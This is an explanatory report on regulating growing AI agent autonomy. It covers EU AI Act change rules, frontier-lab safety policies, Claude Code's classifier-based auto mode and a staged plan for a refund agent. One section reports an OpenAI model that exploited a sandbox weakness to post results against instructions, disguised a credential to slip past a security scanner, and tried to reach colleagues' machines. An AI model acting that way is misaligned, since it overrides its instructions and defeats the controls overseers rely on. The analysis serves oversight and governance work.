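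Even a planned change to one system can impair another. In CERRE's hospital example, the recalibrated software scores patients' risk before surgery. Separate software on the ward uses that score to decide how readily to sound an alarm, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The planned update shifts the scores, so the ward software may work less well even though it hasn't changed. Assessing each system on its own would miss this. An agent that acts on another system's output is vulnerable to the same problem.

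### Dates, guidelines and older systems

The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to Springlex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation*. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. The European Commission did publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May 2026, but Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk and that guidance on the obligations will follow.

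Technical standards are late too, which was one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for planned changes.

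Systems already on the market before these duties apply are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs" (though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030). A company could therefore release a highly autonomous system in November 2027 and keep selling it without carrying out the assessment. Medical devices sold before 1976 had a similar advantage. It is also unclear whether reducing human review counts as a change in "design". If it doesn't, an older hiring tool could gain autonomy after 2027 and remain exempt.

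### From approving every decision to checking a sample

Suppose a provider sells software that recommends which job applicants to reject. At first, a recruiter must approve each rejection. In the initial conformity assessment, the provider documents that once recruiters have overturned fewer than 1% of 5,000 recommendations, the software will reject applicants by itself and recruiters will check a random 5%.

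Having recruiters review every rejection can protect many more applicants than having them review a 5% sample. Suppose the software recommends 10,000 rejections a year, of which 100 are wrong, and careful recruiters who review them all catch 80 of the errors. A 5% sample would contain only about five wrong rejections, so the recruiters would catch about four and the other 96 would stand. The sample could still reveal that the software had become much worse. If the recruiters had been approving every recommendation without reading it, though, switching to a sample would make little difference.

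On the broader reading of the Act, switching off an approval step doesn't meet the definition of a substantial modification if the provider planned it in the initial assessment. On the narrower reading, the provider needs a new assessment if the change affects compliance or the intended purpose, because someone is making the change rather than the software learning it.

If the provider hadn't planned the move, it would probably be a substantial modification. CERRE's list of changes that may affect compliance includes changes to human oversight and added tools and functions that let a system operate more autonomously. The move could also change the intended purpose, which the Act defines to include the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's own documents. A provider that describes its product as an aid to recruiters has less room to make the move without changing that purpose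 than one that describes it as a tool for "managing applications". The refund agent raised the same problem of wording under the FDA's rules.

Even with a plan for changes, the provider must ensure human oversight. Article 14 (on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people responsible must be able to monitor the system, override or reverse its output and stop it. These duties apply both before and after the planned change, and the documentation must explain how the software will stay compliant.

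Whether a 5% sample is enough is a matter of interpretation. Article 14 requires that people can intervene, and for most systems it doesn't expressly require them to approve each decision. But its purpose is to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a recruiter can't reverse a wrong rejection that nobody has noticed. The provider would have a better case if it let rejected applicants ask for a human review and returned to full approval when the sample showed too many errors. It should also make sure the software can't choose its own sample. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, cites another recital under which systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they can't override. EU data protection law separately restricts decisions made solely by automated means, so the plan could satisfy the AI Act and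 still be unlawful.

The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Outside these exceptions, a provider can't plan to have people check only a sample of identifications later, however good the system's record. The rule works as a limit on autonomy because it specifies the human step that must remain. The general duty of oversight is less specific, which leaves providers and regulators more room to disagree about what it requires.

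A customer would also depart from the plan if it bypassed the approval step before the software met the 1% criterion, and it might then become the provider of a modified system. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must give a new provider the technical documentation and tell it about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out changes that make its system high-risk. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about the change.

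### Reference models in the Code of Practice

CERRE notes that general-purpose AI systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline to compare their changes against. If a developer gives such a system tools and the ability to plan, it might start comparing job applicants as part of a larger task, even though nobody decided to use it for hiring.

The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind these systems. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", such as help with making chemical weapons. The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet this requirement. According to the Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a developer complies with the Act, but developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed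 as adequate.

The Code's safety chapter lets a developer reduce some of its work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. To serve as a reference, a model must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received the report on it. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can also qualify. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the reference model and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

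The developer compares the new model with the reference model separately for each systemic risk. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The new model must also have no known difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. A smaller or specialised model derived from an assessed one can pass, but its origin alone isn't enough, because further training may have weakened its safeguards. The developer must still assess a model that passes, but can skip some demanding steps, including independent external evaluation.

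A developer therefore usually has to compare a new model with a fully assessed one, and can't simply use its last release. One gap is the allowance for models from before the Code, some of which never went through an equivalent assessment. Another, which depends on interpretation, is that a model that relied on a reference may complete its own assessment and then become the reference for the next model. If a developer accepts a one-point increase on a benchmark as minor and changes the reference each time, ten models could add ten points while each comparison looks harmless, as in the FDA's chains of predicates. The developer could avoid this by also comparing each model with the first reference.

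Unlike the surgical mesh clearances, the Code has a rule for reference models that turn out to be unsafe. A developer that relied on one has six months to find another suitable reference model or meet the requirements it had skipped.

### When a developer must update its report

Under the Code, a developer's report on a model must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A baseline for MCAS should have included something close to this list, so that it recorded the assumptions as well as the result. If the developer has reasonable grounds to think that the explanation has been materially undermined, it must update the report.

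The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power to run the model, and changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the developer makes a deliberate change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the developer generally also sends the AI Office an updated report every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed or another exception applies.

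Under the Code, a change in a model's tools or autonomy can trigger an update only if it materially affects a systemic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. The Code also lists the level of human oversight as a source of systemic risk. It sets no limit on autonomy and no number of new tools that would trigger an update.

Permissions that customers grant are harder to regulate through the Code. If the refund shop raises its agent's limit from $50 to $298, the model stays the same and its developer may never find out. Even if thousands of shops did this, the developer would have to notice the pattern and connect it to a systemic risk before the Code required a new report.

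## How AI developers reassess models and widen agents' permissions

AI developers decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new safety assessment. Anthropic published its first policy on this in September 2023, almost two years before the EU's Code of Practice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes three early policies under which developers typically test a model during training and before and after deployment. These policies mainly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. An agent's day-to-day autonomy depends more on product settings, which developers, their customers and individual users can all change.

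### Four times the compute or six months

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic tested a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older design would with four times the computing power. The three-month tests covered gains from further training and better tools.

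Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model only just avoided the warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold by the next test, to two-thirds of the dangerous level, so Anthropic should still notice in time. If a model triggered the warning before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause its training.

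The calculation depends on the margin being six. After a year, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that margin and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence.

Anthropic rewrote its triggers for reassessing models in October 2024. Under the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if its effective compute had at least quadrupled, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of improvements from further training and other techniques.

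This rule measured cumulative change from a baseline that reset after each comprehensive assessment. If every new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the last, the third would reach 3.4 times the baseline and the fourth 5.1 times, so the fourth would trigger an assessment. Resetting the baseline was safer here than in the FDA's chains of predicates because the comprehensive assessment had to show that the model was far enough below a set level of dangerous capability, however similar it was to its predecessor.

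The six months' worth of improvements included agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. The time limit restricted how long changes could accumulate but not how large they could become, and the rule covered a model's capabilities rather than its permissions.

Anthropic said it extended the interval from three months to six because the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality testing. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, called the new triggers weaker. It also objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, instead of promising one at least every six months. The second objection seems stronger, since the deadline had little effect unless somebody checked it.

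### Risk reports since February 2026

By early 2026, the capability levels had become hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. As an extra precaution, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which served as a fixed baseline.

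Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which introduced regular Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, any internal model that carries out large-scale research fully autonomously, and any other internal model whose risks significantly exceed those in an earlier report.

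Anthropic publishes an additional analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that determination to publish the analysis.

| Policy | When Anthropic reassesses | Comparator | Do tools and permissions count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 (2023) | Every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | The last test | Tools, through the three-month tests |
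| Version 2.2 (2025) | Fourfold increase or six months of improvements | The last comprehensively assessed model | Agent scaffolding, through the six-month clock |
| Version 3.4 (2026) | Every three to six months, or sooner after a significant increase | All models with a published risk analysis | Access and reliance, in one threshold |

"Significantly" has no numerical threshold, so Anthropic has the same freedom to interpret the word as a device manufacturer has under the FDA's rule. But the regular reports limit how long Anthropic can put off an analysis.

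Anthropic's policy now considers permissions in one threshold, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act autonomously and evade detection. A model that hasn't changed could cross this threshold if a company gave it more access. But whether a public model needs an additional analysis depends only on its capability. If Anthropic lets an existing model do more without asking for approval, the company may not have to report the change until its next regular Risk Report. Similarly, nuclear operators report many changes to the NRC only after making them.

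The new policy also weakened a commitment that had worked as a limit. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to putting adequate safeguards in place whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its closest competitors have strong safety measures. In other cases, it says it would still strongly consider pausing. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. This argument is serious, but the resulting policy usually requires the company to explain a risk rather than keep it below a fixed level.

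Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and twice changed how it defines the threshold for automated AI research. In July, it specified that AI progress has to accelerate overall, so the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic published its reasons, and its board has to approve such changes, but no regulator has to. A nuclear operator that changed its calculation method in its own favour would often need the NRC's permission.

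### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework required tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase, or two doublings, so OpenAI's was half as large.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. This second framework covers models released to the public, and internal use only where a model might circumvent oversight. It therefore includes some risks from an agent's access and behaviour even if no customer uses the model.

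*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes who responds when a test raises concern. At Google DeepMind, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold". At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee.

An alert threshold doesn't require a comparison with an earlier model, so a series of small improvements can't move it. But if the threshold is based only on capability, a company can keep adding permissions to a model below it without triggering an alert.

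### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy shows how much can change without a new model. It measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median barely changed from about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic therefore thinks that better models can't be the only cause, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The figure is an imperfect measure, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

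Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. If so, autonomy could keep rising for some time even if nobody released a better model, and a trigger based on effective compute wouldn't detect the increase.

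Among customers' agents, people were also less involved in complex tasks, where 67% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into whole sessions and can't see whether a customer checks the results later, so it has limited knowledge of how much autonomy its customers' agents have.

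### An AI model that approves actions

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that sorts actions by risk. Claude may read files and edit those inside the user's project without review. A classifier reviews other actions, including most shell commands and anything that reaches the internet. It receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

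A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has flagged. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff sessions | Blocked unnecessarily | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
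| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

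Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test on deliberately ambiguous cases, in which the miss rate was much higher. The rate depends heavily on which cases the testers choose.

Anthropic could adjust the balance between interruptions and misses by retuning the second stage, without changing Claude or any user's settings. A medical device manufacturer that loosened a safeguard this way might have to file with the FDA.

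### The comparison behind the new default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and presents its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

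A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers therefore let through 910 dangerous commands, and auto mode let through 116. At these rates, auto mode would let through more in total only if it led Claude to attempt nearly eight times as many. Agents that run for longer will probably attempt more, but that is a large margin. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have paid less attention than they would have with something to lose.

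Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups could explain part of this gap.

The choice of baseline matters more than these details. Anthropic compared auto mode with human review as it was by then, when users were approving 97% of prompts. Its earlier engineering article acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. If the baseline is always current practice, every decline in people's attention makes it easier to justify removing them from review. The refund shop could avoid this by recording how many planted errors its staff caught when the reviewers first approved the agent, and using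 that number as the baseline.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. It said it had strengthened auto mode across its products in response to its tests, but the data it published were specifically for Claude Code. A person who uses Claude for email or shopping may face different dangers than a programmer does.

### Developers, organisations and users

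The new default increased the agent's autonomy for users who used to read every prompt, but moving to auto mode reduced it for those who had switched off all the checks. Many users had already loosened their settings. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

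| Who | What they can change in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model, the default mode, and how cautious the classifier is |
| The organisation that deploys it | The default for its staff, which outside services the classifier trusts, and which actions it never allows |
| The user | Rules that let commands run unasked, and the mode for each session |

Anthropic's scaling policy binds only Anthropic. Garner Health, a customer, used its own settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A rule that applied only to developers would not have covered that decision or any of the permissions that individual users wrote for themselves.

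Developers can still limit what users and deploying organisations do. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores a user's broadest permission rules, such as one that allows any shell command, because they would let Claude bypass the classifier. These rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. The deploying organisation is better placed to maintain a baseline, because it can set the default for everyone and knows what its agents can reach. It can also turn auto mode off.

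### The model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

A model sometimes gains autonomy without anyone changing its permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work for very long periods and gave to a limited number of employees. When it met a restriction, it kept looking for ways around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

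In one case, OpenAI told the model to report the results of an experiment only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The experiment's public instructions asked participants to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner so it could try to retrieve other systems' private solutions to its task.

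The weakness in the sandbox had mattered less with earlier models because they gave up. Their lack of persistence was an unlisted safeguard, much as Boeing's safety case for MCAS depended on how quickly pilots would react. So if the refund shop installs a new model and keeps every limit, it should test whether each limit holds against a model that keeps trying.

OpenAI withdrew access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also made the model's actions more visible to users and added monitoring that evaluates a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. Checks on single actions had been inadequate because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A cumulative-change rule addresses the same problem over several years instead of within one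 task.

To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

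This is weak evidence for anything beyond limited access. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases, the share that the safeguards caught, or an acceptance criterion. It compared the new safeguards with the old ones on known failures, so the result shows an improvement but not whether the system was safe enough. The safeguards could also fit those failures too closely. Anthropic had guarded against this problem in one test of auto mode by having an outside company, Apollo Research, try attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

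The judgement of low severity is also questionable. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' machines, and failed. Both actions may have been harmless here, but a lucky outcome is weak evidence of what the same action would do elsewhere.

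OpenAI kept the restored access limited and monitored, which suits this kind of evidence, but it named no fixed baseline for later expansions. If it justifies the next expansion by showing that its newest safeguards work better than the previous ones, the baseline will have shifted, and access may have grown faster than protection.

OpenAI restricted its work again in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It required stronger isolation and tighter network restrictions, with the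 strictest controls for Astra and other cyber-related work. Some of Astra's training and testing met the new standards, but many workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to upgraded environments.

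## A change plan for one agent, worked through

Researchers have proposed several ways to control how much autonomy an agent may gain, and Utah has approved a staged plan for software that renews prescriptions. These proposals and Utah's plan, together with the FDA's format, are enough to draft a plan for the refund agent.

### Proposals for controlling permitted autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate for AI agents. The developer first makes an "autonomy case", arguing from evidence that its agent will behave at a given level of autonomy and no higher. An outside certifier then runs private tests on a working copy of the agent and either issues the certificate or asks for changes. The five levels depend on the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only switch the agent off.

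The developer has to renew the certificate if it changes the model, prompts, tools or environment. The certifier may speed up the renewal if the update is minor and the certifier has approved an earlier version. This is sensible for one update, but a certifier that always relied on its previous approval would again be comparing each version only with the last one. The levels are also too coarse for the refund agent, which would be at level 4, where the user is an approver, whether its limit was $50 or $298. Nobody has tested the certificates yet.

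In *Separating Capability from Permission*, ExxonMobil engineers describe a scheme they already use. They first assess what an agent can do, then decide how much of that to allow. One of their systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could carry out a whole repair alone, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells and only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well. Both systems have permissions one level below their capability. The company can raise a permission later without reassessing the capability, but the engineers name no test result that would justify doing so, and they report no outcome figures.

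*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes reducing an agent's authority when the evidence behind it no longer applies, even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, a trading agent tested in calm markets might lose permission to trade alone during a crash. New evidence can restore or widen the agent's authority, but only up to a ceiling set by the person or organisation it acts for. The system also numbers each state of authority, so it can reject an order if the agent's authority shrinks after the order is approved but before it is sent. The tests so far cover only simulated trading.

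*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives explicit rules for promoting and demoting an agent separately for each of its skills. To gain more freedom, the agent must need fewer human corrections in its latest batch of work than it did three batches earlier. Its correction rate must also be low, and a person must authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic if quality falls. An agent that never needs correcting can't improve on its record, so it never qualifies for promotion. A fixed standard would work better. The paper's pilot didn't test promotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and another AI model scored the answers.

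### A simulated gate for self-changing software

The closest thing to a tested change plan for agents is in Akhtyamov's *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026). He simulated software that screens a lender's customers and flags suspicious ones. The software may change its own settings and choice of checks, but not its underlying model. The permitted changes and the rule for accepting them are fixed in advance, so Akhtyamov argues that a provider could describe them in its first assessment under the EU's AI Act and use the exemption for planned changes.

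The rule accepts a change only if it significantly reduces one kind of error and causes errors in at most 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right. In 90 simulated runs, 144 of 7,449 proposed changes passed, and none of the accepted changes increased errors on cases that the rule hadn't used.

Akhtyamov also ran the software without the gate, so it adopted any change that reduced the errors visible at the time. It accepted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged. Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of the others. They therefore saw the false alarms but few of the misses, and a change that flagged fewer people looked like an improvement.

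The refund shop could make the same mistake. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but hardly anyone complains about receiving money they weren't owed. A shop that judged its agent by complaints would gradually make it more generous.

Akhtyamov's results are limited because the simulation contained no language model and the list of possible changes already included the right answers. He calls the absence of harmful changes a weak test, because the cases he held back were very similar to those the gate used. The gate also compares each change only with the current version, so bio-creep could still occur over a longer series of changes than in these runs, where the gate accepted at most four. In the hardest setting, the gate was too strict, rejecting the correct change in half the runs because random noise alone exceeded the 0.5% tolerance.

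### Medical change plans for agents

Some researchers want to apply the FDA's change plans directly to agents. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats these plans as the decisive US regulatory tool for medical agents that keep changing after approval. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan isn't blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

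An FDA discussion paper also names change plans as one possible way to handle changes after a product goes on sale, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Such changes include updates by the outside company that supplies the underlying model. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the proposed risk scheme has two axes, the harm that a wrong output could cause and how autonomously the software acts. If the FDA adopted this scheme, removing an approval step could by itself move a device into a higher risk group. But the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.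 The agency took comments until 19 October 2026.

### Utah's staged agreements

Utah has gone further and allowed human approval to be removed in stages for real patients. Under a 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy (2026), Doctronic runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews the renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, and physicians review the decisions for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases and the third as random sampling.

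Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, sets numerical acceptance criteria, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion moves to monthly random samples only after meeting both criteria. The system may not issue new prescriptions or change doses at any stage. In medical-device terms, this is a change plan for autonomy, with fixed steps, a test for each and a list of exclusions.

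The first criterion allows four disagreements in 250 requests. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals in all 1,250 requests, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 400, at 95% confidence. The stages are reasonable for finding common mistakes, but they can't rule out rare, serious ones.

After seven months, Doctronic was still in its first phase. In the first five months, its system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed cases in which the first had wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. Because only disagreements got a second review, that review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% criterion, though that criterion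 doesn't apply to Doctronic, and a physician who wants more information has not necessarily found a mistake.

Physicians also judged 31% of the system's refusals to renew too cautious, and Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The tuned system would be a new version, so the earlier agreement rates would be weaker evidence for moving it to the next phase. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

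### A draft plan for the refund agent

The following example plan gradually raises the agent's $50 limit. The shop's reviewers would have to choose figures to suit its business. A serious error is a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it, or a message that reveals another customer's data. Other mistakes, such as refunding slightly too much, count as ordinary errors.

| Part of the plan | Content |
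|---|---|
| Baseline | The agent as last fully assessed: model version, prompts, tools, $50 limit, refunds and errors per month, and the share of planted errors that staff catch |
| Permitted steps | Raise the limit to $62, $77, $96, $120 and $150, in that order |
| Ceiling | $150 per refund, $1,000 per hour and $8,000 per eight-hour unattended shift |
| Excluded changes | Cancelling subscriptions, changing bank accounts, adding tools, lengthening unattended shifts and changing the audit method |
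| Test before each step | Auditors judge 459 of the agent's proposals for refunds between the current limit and the next |
| Acceptance criteria | No serious errors in the 459; expected monthly loss at most $1,000 above the baseline; accuracy at most two percentage points below that of any earlier approved version |
| After each step | Staff check the first 250 refunds in the new range within a day of payment |
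| Monitoring | Auditors check a random 5% of all paid refunds, and the shop regularly plants errors to test its staff |
| Rollback | A serious error or an overdue audit returns the agent to its previous limit |
| Events that void the plan | A new or updated underlying model, a new refund policy, a new kind of fraud, or two years since approval |

The auditors judge refunds just above the current limit because the agent would decide those alone next. Thousands of good decisions about $20 refunds are weaker evidence of how it would handle $60 refunds, which may attract different customers and frauds. Staff still decide these larger refunds during the test, so they can catch a mistaken proposal before any money is paid.

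The hourly and shift ceilings equal the most the agent could already pay out at the baseline. With a limit of $150 per refund, it can make only six refunds of that size in an hour before the payment software stops it. The agent can now issue refunds three times as large on its own, but the most it can lose in one unattended shift stays at $8,000.

The agent may never reach the $150 ceiling. Suppose that at the last step it would make 2,600 refunds a month, get 1% wrong and lose $70 on each mistake. The expected loss would be $1,820 a month, which is $1,220 above the $600 baseline, so the agent would fail the second criterion. The shop could take the last step only if the error rate fell below about 0.88%.

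A rollback has to be automatic, since staff may take days to agree that something is wrong. The payment software should also recheck any refunds still in the queue against the lower limit. Otherwise the agent could keep issuing refunds under a permission it no longer has.

A new underlying model voids the approval for the $50 limit as well as the later steps, because the reviewers assessed the old model. The shop should keep using the old model or have staff approve every refund until the reviewers have assessed the new one. Keeping the old model may be difficult if an outside company hosts it. Akhtyamov acknowledges that his design can't prevent a supplier from changing the model. He suggests fixing the model version and regularly repeating the same test prompts, which should reveal some unannounced changes.

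A new refund policy voids the plan because answers marked correct in the old audits may now be wrong. In Akhtyamov's simulation, a gate that still used the old rules rejected all 8,490 proposed changes, including 470 proposals of exactly the right change. The shop would have to judge the stored cases again under the new policy.

### How many refunds to check

If the agent makes serious errors at a rate *p*, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show that the rate is below *p*₀, with at most a chance α of passing an agent at or above that rate, the auditors need

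*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*₀)

cases without a serious error.

| Rate to rule out | Cases needed at 95% confidence | Cases needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The draft plan uses 99% confidence because it contains five steps. If all five were unacceptable and the shop tested each independently at a 5% error rate, the chance of wrongly passing at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. At a 1% error rate, the chance would be about 4.9%. It couldn't exceed 5% even if the tests were related, because the five 1% chances add up to 5%.

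The plan uses 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000 because the lower rate would require a much longer and larger audit. In the earlier example, raising the limit to about $122 gave the agent another 500 refunds a month, or roughly 125 for each of the four raises. At that rate, the auditors need almost four months to collect 459 cases and just over three years to collect 4,603. The larger audit would also take about three years to save as much review work as it required, since it examines 4,603 refunds to save staff from examining 125 a month. Even a serious error rate of 1 in 100 in the first new range would cost at most about $78 a month in wrong refunds.

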